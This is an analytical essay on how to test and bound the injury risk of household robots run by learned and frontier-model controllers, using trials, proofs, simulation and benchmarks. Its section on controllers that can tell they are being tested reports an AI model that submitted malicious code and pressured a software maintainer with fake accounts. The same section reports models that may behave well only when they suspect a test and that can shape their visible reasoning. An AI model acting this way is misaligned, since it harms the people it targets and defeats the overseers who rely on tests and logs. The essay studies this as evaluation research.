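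Testers check the design by *fault injection*. They introduce one fault at a time, such as cutting a sensor cable, connecting a signal wire to the power supply, freezing a processor or holding a relay closed. After each fault, the robot should either still stop when it has to or detect the fault and stop at once. These tests take days or weeks and often expose a mistake in the wiring or software that the calculation missed. They cannot confirm the failure rate, which still depends on the component data and on buyers using the parts as their makers intended.

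Level d still allows a dangerous failure every 25 to 250 days across a fleet of 10,000 robots working four hours a day. The risk from each failure depends on how soon someone discovers it. Suppose the safeguard fails once in a million hours, and once in 100 hours the learned controller makes a movement that requires it. If nobody discovers the failure, it will almost always lead to an unprotected movement eventually. If an additional check before each four-hour session reveals failures, only about 2% of them lead to an unprotected movement, and the rate falls to one such movement per 50 million hours.

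### The crawling child

Suppose the robot relies on a camera and a learned detector to stop for children, and the detector classifies a child crawling out from behind a sofa as a cushion. The camera, cable, processor and motor cut-off all work, so the level d calculation does not count the mistake as a failure. The standard also sets rules for developing software, but those rules help engineers find where software departs from its specification, and a learned detector has no specification.

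The detector can easily miss children more often than the hardware fails. If a child comes close once every ten hours and the detector misses one approach in 1,000, the robot misses a child every 10,000 hours. That is 100 times the highest failure rate that level d allows. To match level d, the detector could miss at most one approach in 100,000. Supporting that would take 300,000 approaches without a miss, as with the speed limiter, but testers cannot produce them on a bench because they would have to include many different children, clothes, postures, rooms and lighting conditions.

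A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever reflects its beam, so it does not need to recognize objects. It can stop the robot for a cushion as well as for a crawling child, which slows the robot down but makes the safeguard much easier to test. A scanner that sweeps one flat plane near the floor will miss a hand reaching down from a sofa, so the maker may have to add pressure-sensitive skin or a second scanner.

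### Filters that interpret the scene

*Semantic safety filters* use language and vision models to identify which movements are dangerous in a particular scene, then enforce those limits with conventional mathematics. They can account for differences that a distance sensor cannot detect, such as whether the robot is holding a sponge or a cup of water.

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues built such a filter for a robot arm in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024). Cameras produce a three-dimensional map of labelled objects. For each object, the language model GPT-4o then outputs which positions would be unsafe, such as holding a cup of water above a laptop. It also outputs whether the arm should approach more cautiously or keep the cup upright. The software turns the unsafe positions into barrier functions. Where the output calls for caution, the software reduces α so that the arm approaches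 the boundary more slowly.

The researchers tested each filter on 40 movements that a person had commanded remotely. When the arm held a cup of water near some books, a filter that only prevented collisions let it break the semantic rules 65% of the time. With the semantic filter, the arm broke none in all 40 runs. In a separate test, the filter did not slow operators down; they completed 132 tasks an hour with it and 120 without it.

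This result shows that the arm obeyed the rules the software generated, not that the rules were complete. On a set of more than 50 known constraints, GPT-4o produced 99% of the necessary ones, but 40% of the constraints it produced were unnecessary. The researchers adjusted the prompt until it performed well enough on their validation data, so the share of necessary constraints it produces is probably lower in unfamiliar scenes. The filter also penalised tilting the cup instead of forbidding it, and nothing in the scenes moved unless the robot moved it.

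Ravichandran and colleagues applied the idea to mobile robots. Their system, CORE, receives no map or list of hazards. A vision-language model generates rules from the camera image, such as "avoid the area around the wet-floor sign". Other software finds the sign in the image and marks the area on a floor map, and a barrier function keeps the robot out of that area.

CORE was tested in 30 laboratory trials with a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot. In 15 of them, the robot's ordinary controller tried to enter an area that the scene marked as unsafe. CORE prevented this in 13, while a filter that only avoided obstacles prevented it in none. In the other 15 trials, the planned route was safe, and CORE let the robot complete it in 13.

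One of the four failures occurred because the model wrote a rule that was too strict. In the others, the software misidentified something or put the boundary in the wrong place. The mathematics enforced the boundary it received in every trial, but it could not correct a wrong one. Thirty trials are too few to show that enforcement is highly reliable, since the failure rate could still be almost 10%.

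The vision-language model took 4.1 seconds on average to produce its rules. A robot walking at 1.4 m/s covers 5.7 m in that time, so CORE may react quickly enough to a wet-floor sign but not to a toddler. Its guarantee assumes that no new observation will reclassify the robot's current position as unsafe, an assumption that fails when a child runs up to the robot. Ravichandran and colleagues calculated that at least 90% of journeys would avoid unsafe areas if their estimate of the model's errors was right. The tea robot's collision claim allows one injury in 7.3 million hours. Entering an unsafe area rarely injures anyone, but a 90% guarantee is still far too weak to support that claim.

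A maker can still use such a filter if it is only allowed to tighten the limits that simpler safeguards set. A mistaken rule can then stop the robot from serving a cup of tea, but the speed limiter and scanner still work as before if a rule is missing. Even so, Tsai and colleagues warn that a planner, monitor and controller can each work as designed while all relying on the same outdated picture of the scene. Testers can look for this by freezing the camera feed or delaying it by two seconds, then checking whether anything still stops the robot.

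### What mathematics can prove

A formal proof covers every input that fits its assumptions, so it is well suited to small pieces of safety software. Engineers can prove that a speed limiter never outputs a value above its cap, whatever number it receives, or that the monitor cuts the power if the main computer sends no signal for 20 milliseconds.

Such proofs used to be too expensive for most makers. Proving the seL4 operating-system kernel correct took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification firm Theorem. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches for crashes by feeding programs huge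 numbers of unusual inputs.

A proof of 180 million lines is too long for people to read, but they don't need to read it. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small, verified program checks every step and rejects any invalid proof, so mistakes the AI makes along the way do not matter. People still have to read the statement being proved and judge whether it is the right one.

The proofs in this project established a narrow statement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 test programs built from the libraries each finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs under 64 MB on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They don't rule out a library decoding an image wrongly. But Claude proved these properties for the compiled code that the processor runs,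 so the result doesn't depend on the compiler translating the program correctly. This could make it affordable for a robot maker to verify the code of a limiter or monitor again after every update.

A tiny example shows how researchers prove a property of a neural network. Suppose the network sets the robot's speed v from its distance d to a person:

p = max(0, 2d − 0.8), q = max(0, d − 1.5), v = p − q

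For any distance d from 0 to 0.4 m, 2d − 0.8 lies between −0.8 and 0, so p is zero. Over the same range, d − 1.5 is negative, so q is also zero. The network therefore stops the robot at every distance in that range.

Each unit either outputs zero or passes its value on, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations to consider. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues ruled out most combinations early and proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks of that size, each with only five inputs. Later tools have verified image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they usually prove only that very small changes to a given picture leave its label unchanged. Vision-language-action models often have billions of parameters, and no proof of this kind shows that one will recognise a child.

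### Where the proofs stop

A proof can show how the robot responds to a sensor reading, but not that the reading is correct. For example, an engineer can prove that the robot slows down whenever the measured distance falls below 2 m, but the measurement may be wrong when the beam passes through a glass door. Proofs about braking also depend on assumptions about the floor's grip, and proofs about avoiding people depend on assumptions about how fast they move.

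*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) found little formal support for long tasks that involve a lot of physical contact. Handing someone a mug, for example, is difficult to model because the outcome depends on friction, the liquid and when the person's fingers close.

A proof still makes the remaining work more definite. Suppose engineers prove that the robot cannot injure anyone in a collision as long as four assumptions hold:

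- The distance sensor is accurate to within 10 cm.
- The floor allows braking at 2 m/s².
- Nobody approaches faster than 2 m/s.
- The processor and brakes work.

An injury can then occur only if at least one assumption fails, so the injury rate cannot exceed the sum of the four failure rates. This bound holds whether or not the failures are independent, whereas multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards requires independence.

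If the four assumptions share the limit of one injury in 7.3 million hours equally, each can fail at most once in 29 million hours. Even the best level d hardware fails about once in ten million hours, so the processor and brakes would need level e. The other three assumptions would almost certainly fail more often in a real home. Most of those failures would injure nobody, but the maker has to measure what fraction would by testing the robot on wet floors, behind glass doors and in front of fast-moving dummies.

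## Testing the learned controller on real robots

No simple safeguard can tell whether a toddler is sitting under the mug, so the tea robot's scald claim depends heavily on how well the learned controller carries and hands over drinks. Testers can check this directly by having the robot serve drinks many times, with lukewarm water instead of tea and dummies instead of children. These trials are slow because someone has to refill the mug, reset the room and watch each run. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) puts the feasible number at about 10 to 60 runs per setting.

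### Planning a trial

The maker starts by choosing homes and chores that match the operating conditions in its claim. If one customer household in ten has a child under five, a random sample of 30 homes will include about three such homes, too few to learn much. The maker can instead recruit 15 such homes, report their results separately, and give them a combined weight of one-tenth in any overall average.

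The scenes need variety as well. For a robot carrying a hot drink, Tsai and colleagues list five sources of change:

- the surroundings, such as a chair that someone moves into the robot's path
- the robot's own state, such as a new request while it is still holding the mug
- the command, such as an instruction to go dangerously fast
- a fault, such as a person the software has missed
- physical conditions, such as a slippery floor

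A trial plan can reserve a fixed number of deliveries for each.

Before the first run, the maker writes down what counts as a pass. In *LA4VLA* (2026), a robot arm had to put a drink in one of four cells, and a run succeeded if the drink stood upright and stable in the right cell within 1,000 control steps. That criterion is clear, but under it a tea robot could splash someone on the way and still pass. A better plan is to weigh the mug before and after each run, which reveals a loss of a few millilitres, and to dye the water so that it shows on the dummy's clothes.

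Lighting, battery charge and testers' habits change over a day, so a maker comparing two versions of a controller should not test one in the morning and the other in the afternoon. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at the Toyota Research Institute (TRI) addressed this by having testers run every controller once, in random order, for each starting arrangement of objects. Between runs, the testers rebuilt the arrangement by matching the live camera picture to a stored image laid over it.

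TRI's testers also did not know which controller was running. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at seven universities and research institutes chose their own tasks but compared pairs of controllers double-blind. Blinding matters at least as much when scoring harm as when scoring success, because a scorer who knows that the robot is running the new, supposedly safer version may overlook a small splash.

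Even careful scorers make mistakes. TRI had separate reviewers recheck about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs, and the reviewers disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of cases. Errors at that rate would hardly affect a success rate near 50%, but they would make it impossible to establish from scorers' verdicts alone that a robot spills less than once in 1,000 deliveries. This is another reason to use a scale.

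The maker should record harm separately from task success. In *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a controller called LingBot-VLA v2 scored 0% on two tasks. In one, it failed 25 times to put a marker in a holder. In the other, a drawer task on a different robot, the testers stopped for safety reasons after one run and scored the remaining 24 as zero. The results table marks the difference with a dagger, but the percentages alone don't show it. A maker needs at least five counts: completed without harm, completed with harm, failed without harm, failed with harm, and runs in which an operator stepped in.

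### What fifty clean deliveries can show

Suppose the robot delivers 50 mugs without a spill. The failure-free formula gives a 95% upper confidence bound on its spill rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%. In a household that asks for ten drinks a day, that rate would mean about 212 spills a year, or four a week.

Many published trials are smaller than that. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) ran each physical task ten times, and the drink test in *LA4VLA* had 20 runs. Nguyen and colleagues used 25 for each combination of controller and task in one part of their study, and TRI used 50 for each combination of task, controller and test condition. Figure's test in 30 unfamiliar homes had 420 trials, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. The table shows what the tea robot's maker could conclude from the same numbers of deliveries if none spilled.

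| Clean deliveries | 95% bound on the spill rate | Spills a year at the bound, ten deliveries a day | Trial of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 945 | *Beyond Data Scaling*, per task |
| 20 | 13.9% | 508 | *LA4VLA*, drink placing |
| 25 | 11.3% | 412 | Nguyen and colleagues, per controller and task |
| 50 | 5.8% | 212 | TRI, per task, controller and condition |
| 420 | 0.7% | 26 | Figure, all homes and chores |

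One spill in 50 deliveries raises the bound to 9.1%. A test with no spills can also be luck. A robot that averages one spill per 100 deliveries has a 61% chance of completing 50 without a spill, but it would spill about 37 times a year in that household.

These are rates of spills, not scalds, and most spills would land on the floor. But the tea robot's claim allows only one level 2 scald in 7.3 million deliveries, and excluding any plausible share of spills as harmless would not bring the rates that low. A trial of 50 deliveries is useful for finding gross faults and for choosing between versions of a controller.

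### Stopping early

A maker that finds the new version only slightly better after 50 runs of each may want to add another 20. As with failure-free testing, extending the test after seeing the results makes a false verdict more likely.

Snyder and colleagues, from TRI and Princeton, designed a test that lets the maker check the results after every pair of runs, one with each version. The maker first sets the acceptable risk of wrongly declaring one version better (say 5%) and the maximum number of runs (say 50 of each). The method divides the risk evenly, so each pair adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk allowed so far. The maker stops and declares the leading version better if the score is so lopsided that two equally good controllers would produce it less often than the risk allowed so far permits. If this hasn't happened by the 50th pair, the maker declares neither version better.

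In one experiment, a robot folded a towel successfully in 56% of runs with an early version of its controller and 92% with a later one. The researchers did 50 runs of each, but the method would have let them stop after 19. Controllers with closer success rates take far more runs to compare. Two published controllers put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of runs, and 100 runs of each were not enough to tell which was better.

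Comparing controllers on rare events takes many runs, even when one controller has none. In a simulated cube-stacking task, the two controllers succeeded in 0% and 3% of runs, and the method needed 225 runs of each to tell them apart at a stricter 1% risk. The same arithmetic would apply to comparing a controller that never spills with one that spills three times in 100. Sequential testing can help a maker reject a clumsy update within a day or two, but it only compares two versions, so it can't show whether the better one is safe enough to sell.

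### Recent trials, and how well robots did

TRI's study is a good example of how to test a learned controller. The team trained controllers on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and ran 1,800 real-world trials with pairs of robot arms at a table. Controllers trained on many tasks and then tuned to one did better overall than controllers trained on that task alone, and their performance held up better when the objects or the robot station changed. On one task, setting a breakfast table, the controller trained only on that task never succeeded.

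The success rates are a poor measure of reliability because TRI aimed for tasks that the robots would complete about half the time, which makes differences easiest to detect. For the same reason, the team avoided changing conditions in ways that made a large share of runs fail. A safety tester wants to include those changes, because customers need the maker to find the lighting or the mug that makes the robot fail.

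Nguyen and colleagues tested robots outside the laboratory. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, paid testers made 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes in Malaysia, food courts, libraries and factories. In each comparison, two unnamed controllers attempted the same task on the same robot. Of the eight controllers tested, five were vision-language-action models. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, were *frontier models* (large general-purpose AI models from leading companies) connected to the robot through software.

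No controller succeeded in more than 13% of attempts in any of six categories of task, such as stacking, opening things or handling cloth. The success rate fell from 31% on the tasks testers rated easiest to 0.4% on the hardest. The frontier models did about as well as the specialised ones. In 901 direct comparisons, the frontier model got further in 394, the specialised model got further in 265, and the rest were ties.

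In a second part of the study, the researchers gave each vision-language-action model 100 demonstrations of a task and retested it. The best model then completed 94% of runs on a two-armed robot, but no model completed any of five tasks on the study's only humanoid, a Unitree G1. The models' ranking also varied a lot between robots, so a good record on someone else's robot arm is weak evidence about a household humanoid with the same controller.

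Figure's test is closer to the tea robot's case. The 56% success rate came from 237 successes in 420 trials, in homes the company rented in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from Tencent's technology news service 腾讯科技, describes strict rules. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, with no partial credit. Figure used one fixed version of the controller for each chore, gave every trial its own starting arrangement, and counted a run as failed if a person had to intervene for safety.

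The 420 trials were run in only 30 homes, about 14 in each, and results from the same home are probably related, since a cramped bedroom is likely to cause trouble every time. Treating the trials as independent gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If results within a home had a correlation of 0.2, the trials would carry as much information as about 117 independent ones, and the margin would grow to 9 points. The 0.2 is a guess, but a maker can calculate the real correlation from its own data, and should publish results for each home so that others can too.

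### How far success predicts harm

If a robot succeeds in a fraction s of its runs, and harms someone in a fraction h_s of the successful runs and h_f of the failed ones, its overall harm rate is

h = s × h_s + (1 − s) × h_f

A robot that succeeds less often can be safer. Suppose one robot delivers 95% of drinks but spills water on somebody in one of every 10 failures. Another delivers only 60%, but it usually fails by leaving the mug on the counter and spills water on somebody in one of every 1,000 failures. If neither does any harm when it succeeds, the first wets a person once in 200 attempted deliveries and the second once in 2,500, which makes the second more than twelve times safer.

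If the pass criteria count every harmful run as a failure, a robot that passes 99% of its runs harms someone in at most 1% of them. That limit is still tens of thousands of times higher than the rate claimed for the tea robot. If the criteria ignore what happened during the run, the success rate sets no limit on harm.

Success on one task also does little to predict failure on another. LingBot-VLA v2, whose drawer test was stopped after one run, had opened a drawer in all 25 runs on a different robot. GR00T N1.7 had the best average of all five models on a small, low-cost arm, yet testers stopped its microwave trials on the two-armed robot after nine runs. The testers could stop a run to prevent damage to the robot or nearby objects, so these stops do not measure danger to people.

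Kim and colleagues accept task success, robustness or reliability as evidence of safety only when a study ties it to a reduction in some hazard. They found limited evidence on how safely learned controllers choose actions, and few safety tests for robots that handle objects. Most physical experiments that measure safety, such as the trials of the CORE filter and of the arm that stopped without spilling, test a safeguard. Nobody has published enough paired data to calculate how well a robot's performance on chores predicts injuries in homes.

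A maker can produce some of that data with harmless substitutes. Tsai and colleagues propose, but have not run, one such test, in which a robot wipes up washable paint, is interrupted while rinsing the cloth, and is later asked to wipe a pale chair. Testers would keep the final scene the same, vary whether the cloth was clean, and measure how much paint reaches the chair's white fabric. This would measure harm whether or not the robot finished the chore. The equivalent test for the tea robot would measure how much dyed water reaches a dummy.

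### How a good result can mislead

The most common problem is probably that the test resembles the training. Snyder and colleagues tested one controller on a spill-wiping task. It succeeded in 80% of runs with the white towel and short blue mug from its training, but in 28% with a checked towel and a tall cyan mug. *Rethinking the Practicality of Vision-language-action Model* (2026) reports that the performance of two older controllers fell almost to zero when the background changed and unfamiliar objects were present. In the second part of their study, Nguyen and colleagues recorded the 100 demonstrations at the test site, on the same robot. This was a fair way to compare how the models learn, but it makes the 94% a poor guide to performance in a stranger's kitchen.

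A test report should therefore identify the source of the training data and define "unseen" or "zero-shot". Figure tested its controller in homes and with objects that were new to it, but had already trained it on the same three chores elsewhere, according to 腾讯科技. A report that does neither, or that covers tests only in employees' homes, probably overstates how well the robot will perform for customers.

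Operators who step in before anything happens create a subtler error. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 deliveries without a spill, but a tester grabbed the mug or pressed the stop button in 20 of them. If the maker drops those 20 runs, the remaining 980 give an upper bound of 0.3% on the spill rate. If all 20 would have ended in a spill, the bound is 2.9%. The correct figure is somewhere between the two, and the only way to find it is to replay those situations with water and a dummy, with nobody allowed to interfere. Figure's rule of counting interventions as failures is stricter than leaving them out, but it combines them with harmless failures such as unfolded towels, so we can't tell from the 183 failed trials how often its robots were about to do something dangerous. A report that shows a supervisor in every photograph but gives no count of interventions may contain this error.

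Remote control can inflate a record in the same way. If a person guides the robot through 400 of 1,000 deliveries, only 600 count as tests of the controller, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 0.5%. A bigger concern is that operators are likely to take over when a child is near or the hallway is cluttered, which leaves the controller with the easy deliveries. In a report, phrases such as "hours of operation" or "human-assisted" can hide this.

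Some trials also give the controller more time to respond than it would have in a home. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that many evaluations pause the environment while the model computes its next action. On one benchmark, RoboDojo, published success rates for GPT-6 Astra range from 22% to 85%, depending on the test rules and the software used with the model. A toddler can keep moving while the model computes, so a safety trial has to run in real time, and its report should state that it did.

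Testers may also drop the worst runs from the record. They have good reasons to discard some, such as a run where the camera was never plugged in. But "hardware fault" can also describe a motor that overheated and made the robot drop a mug, which is a harm the customer would experience. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) name incomplete denominators, or run totals that leave some runs out, as a typical blind spot of companies' own tests. Signs of missing runs include gaps in the run numbers and a success rate that no whole number of successes could produce from the reported total.

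Videos need the same check. On the day Figure published its results, its chief executive, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of footage from the 30 homes. That averages 34 seconds for each of the 420 trials, which is too short for a robot to put away 13 toys, so the footage must be sped up or a selection. This doesn't undermine the 56%, since Figure gave the total number of trials, but nobody could check the result from the footage alone. TRI was more open about exclusions, disclosing that its published results leave out some of its nearly 2,700 real runs because those runs came from earlier rounds of testing.

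### When the controller can tell it is being tested

Blinding keeps the testers from knowing which controller is running. If the controller is a frontier model, the maker also has to consider whether it can detect that it is being tested. The robot's cameras will pick up a toddler dummy, tape marks on the floor and a stranger with a tablet, and a model trained on much of the internet can recognise these as signs of a test. If it then moves more carefully, the trial makes the robot look safer than it is. The trial could also make the robot look more dangerous than it is, since a model might reasonably be less careful with a dummy than with a child.

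The best evidence that this matters comes from software agents. In a July 2026 cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards, and the institute says no harm resulted. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute replayed the scenario with different models and instructions. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The drop in attacks therefore does not show whether the newer models are better behaved or only behave better when they suspect a test.

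Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. A maker therefore learns little about how a robot will act by asking its controller whether it is dangerous to hold hot tea over a child. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that recent models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their reasoning shows. A log in which the controller never mentions being tested is therefore weak evidence that it did not notice the test.

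Nobody appears to have measured whether physical robots behave differently when they believe they are being tested. Nguyen and colleagues had frontier models control robots at real sites, but their five research questions were about skill, adaptation and the reliability of rankings. It is less clear how vision-language-action models trained mainly to imitate movements could reason about their situation, but they may also act differently in a room that looks like a laboratory.

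A maker could measure the effect by running the same deliveries with and without the signs of a test. In half of them, testers would stand in view beside a dummy and marked floor. In the other half, consenting adults would go about their day while the robot's ordinary sensors recorded its speed and distance from people. The mug would hold cool water. The maker would compare how often the robot came too close to someone, because injuries would be far too rare to compare. If this happened in 5% of deliveries under obvious test conditions and 10% otherwise, about 430 deliveries of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

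## Using simulation and deliberate searches for failure

In a simulation, testers can put a simulated toddler under the hot mug without burning anyone, while a physical trial has to use a dummy. They can also run thousands of deliveries, while a physical trial rarely goes beyond 60 runs per setting. Makers use simulation to estimate how often a robot will hurt someone and to find out how it could, and these uses need different samples. To estimate a rate, testers draw homes, people and requests in the proportions that customers will have. To find failures, they look for the worst scenes, and as they get better at finding them, their failure count becomes less representative of the rate in use.

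### Why a search gives no rate

In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) compared random testing with a deliberate search for failures. They had four vision-language-action models pick up one of seven simulated objects, such as an apple or a sponge. When they chose the object, its position and its orientation at random, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 failed in 35.6% of scenes. They then used a search program that updated a simple statistical model after each run to predict which scenes would lead to failure. The program generated new candidate scenes and, among those it expected to fail, ran the one least like earlier scenes. With this search, the same version of GR00T failed in 65.3% of scenes.

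Both figures measure how often the robot failed to grasp and lift the object, not how often it caused harm. The comparison shows that failures cluster in ways a program can learn. A search that chose scenes only for being unlike earlier ones found failures 36.5% of the time, hardly better than chance. A maker can use a search that learns these patterns to find a cluster of failures, fix its cause and search again.

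A search that finds no failures doesn't establish a bound on the failure rate. The failure-free formula gives a bound of 0.03% after 10,000 clean runs, but only if the scenes were drawn at random. A search program may spend most of its runs in one corner of one kitchen. Its clean runs would imply a rate below 0.03% only if the scenes it chose were harder than the ones customers will encounter. The maker can check how well the program finds hard scenes by running it on a controller with known faults and counting how many of them it finds.

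### Recovering a rate with importance sampling

Testers can get a rate from a deliberately unrepresentative sample if they know how unrepresentative it is. In *importance sampling*, they run dangerous scenes more often than they occur in life and then count each failure for correspondingly less. If a scene x has probability p(x) in real use and q(x) in the test, each failure in that scene counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure:

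estimated rate = (1/N) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failures in N runs

Suppose a toddler is within reach of the mug in one delivery in 1,000. A random sample of 10,000 simulated deliveries would include only about ten such scenes. So the testers put a toddler within reach in half of the 10,000 runs, and the robot spills on the toddler in 100 of them. That is 1% of all runs, but the test made these scenes 500 times more common than they are in homes. Each spill therefore counts as 1/500, and the estimate is one spill on a toddler in 50,000 deliveries. Random sampling would take about five million runs to produce the same 100 spills.

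The result depends on the figure of one in 1,000, which has to come from observing real homes. If toddlers are actually within reach in one delivery in 200, the true rate is five times higher, and the simulation would not reveal the error. The method also can't account for scenes that the simulation never generates. If no simulated sibling throws a ball at the robot, q is zero for that scene and no weight can correct for it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that engineers have used importance sampling to assess self-driving software, but that the resulting guarantees can be biased because real surroundings are hard to model.

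An adaptive search like the one in *FATE-VLA* usually doesn't record how likely it was to choose each scene, so its results can't be reweighted to estimate the failure rate. The simplest remedy is to set aside a fixed share of the runs for randomly drawn scenes and calculate the rate from those alone.

### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Even a perfectly drawn sample gives the wrong rate if the simulated tea sloshes differently from real tea. Badithela and colleagues correct for this with *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a few real measurements. The testers run some deliveries twice, once on the real robot and once in a simulated copy of the same scene. The average difference between the two results estimates the simulator's error, and the testers add it to the rate from a separate, much larger set of simulated runs:

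corrected rate = simulated rate + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

Suppose the robot spills in 2% of 10,000 simulated deliveries. In 100 trials run both in reality and in simulation, it spills five times in reality and three times in simulation, and two of the trials have a spill in both. The simulator underestimates the spill rate by (5 − 3)/100, or 2 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 4%.

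The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the pairs. The results disagree in four of them (three real spills that the simulator missed and one that it invented), which gives the differences a variance of 0.0396. The simulated runs have a variance of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The standard error is therefore

√(0.0396/100 + 0.0196/10,000) ≈ 0.020

and a rough 95% interval extends 3.9 points either side of 4%, from 0.1% to 7.9%. The 100 real trials alone would have given 5%, with an interval from 0.7% to 9.3%. Ten thousand simulated runs have narrowed the interval by less than a tenth, and a million would hardly improve on that.

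The simulator's usefulness depends on how well it predicts the outcome of each individual trial. In the table, the totals stay the same, and only the number of simulated spills that coincide with real ones changes.

| Simulated spills that coincide with real ones | Corrected rate | Rough 95% interval | Real trials needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 4% | 1.2% to 6.8% | 240 |
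| 2 of 3 | 4% | 0.1% to 7.9% | 119 |
| 1 of 3 | 4% | 0 to 8.8% | 79 |
| 0 of 3 | 4% | 0 to 9.5% | 60 |

In the last two rows, the maker would have done better to ignore the simulator. These intervals use a normal approximation, which is unreliable with so few spills. Badithela and colleagues use a method that remains valid for small samples.

Their experiments with a real robot arm follow the same pattern. The arm picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and the team built a simulated copy of each. For one controller, real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72, and the method saved just over 25% of the real trials. For a second controller, π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving just over 20%. One of π0's four starting positions was harder than the others. When the team left it out, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method saved no real trials. The simulated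 scores reflected the difference between the hard position and the easier ones, but they didn't predict which objects would cause trouble in the easier positions. A robot that is nearly ready for sale has probably had its obvious difficulties fixed, so the remaining failures may be the ones that simulators predict worst.

The method hardly helps with rare harms. If neither the real robot nor the simulated one spills in 100 pairs, the rate of real spills that the simulator misses could still be as high as 3%. Reducing that bound to the tea robot's limit of one level 2 scald in 7.3 million deliveries would take about 22 million pairs without a spill. Each pair includes a real delivery, so the maker would need as many real deliveries as it would without a simulator.

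### Searching with edited photographs and generated video

Building an accurate simulated kitchen can take months, so some researchers start from real camera images instead. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which an image generator changes one feature of an ordinary image, such as the colour of the light. Software then measures how far the controller's internal representation of the edited image lies from those of its training images. The share of edited images beyond a set distance is the predicted failure rate, which can be calculated without running the robot.

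The researchers compared the predictions with more than 500 real trials under twelve changed conditions. On average, the predicted success rates were off by 10 percentage points for one controller and 19 for another. The method correctly predicted that changing the height of the table would matter more than having a person stand close by, which was hard to guess in advance. The table change cut one controller's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made almost no difference. The researchers then collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions, and success rates there rose two- to sevenfold.

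An error of 10 points is small enough for deciding what to test next but far too large for a safety claim. The method also misses anything that does not show in the image, such as the extra mass of a lidded mug when it is full.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, went further by generating entire test runs as video. The team retrained the video generator Veo to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show after each movement. The controller responds to these generated images, and its next movements determine the next images. When compared with more than 1,600 real trials of eight controller versions, the video model's predictions ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates.

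The team also used it to look for unsafe behavior. They added hazards to the scenes, such as sharp objects or a person's hand, and gave the robot instructions it could follow safely only by taking the hazards into account. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot touched the person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed it on a pair of scissors. The real robot made the same mistakes when the team rebuilt these scenes with props.

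This is good evidence that a search in generated video can find real hazards, but the team presents examples rather than counts, so we don't know how many the search misses. The runs also lasted only eight seconds, too short for a tea delivery, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

### What the safety benchmarks found

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers can compare different controllers. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, built one with 32 simulated household tasks that records damage as well as success. Each object, and the robot itself, starts with a "health" of 100. At each step of the simulation, health falls in proportion to how far the load on the object exceeds a threshold:

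damage = Λ × max(load − threshold, 0)

A fragile object gets a low threshold and a high Λ. Similar formulas cover heat, cold and liquid. The researchers ran Nvidia's GR00T without extra training on eight tasks, including these four:

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
| Move an object from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |

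The paper reports 30 runs per task, but every percentage is a multiple of four, which fits 25 runs, not 30. The gap between the columns is too large for this discrepancy to matter. The thresholds are a bigger source of uncertainty because people set them by hand, so the 4% may reflect a strict threshold as much as rough handling by the robot.

A test on a real robot arm suggests that the damage scores track physical risk. Balaji and colleagues trained one controller on all the demonstrations people had recorded without seeing the damage scores, and another only on demonstrations in which no object lost more than 5 points of health. The first behaved unsafely in 15 of 20 real runs, for example by spilling water on a laptop, and the second in 3 of 20. A maker could use the same approach to train a gentler robot, but the scores measure damage to objects and the robot, not harm to people.

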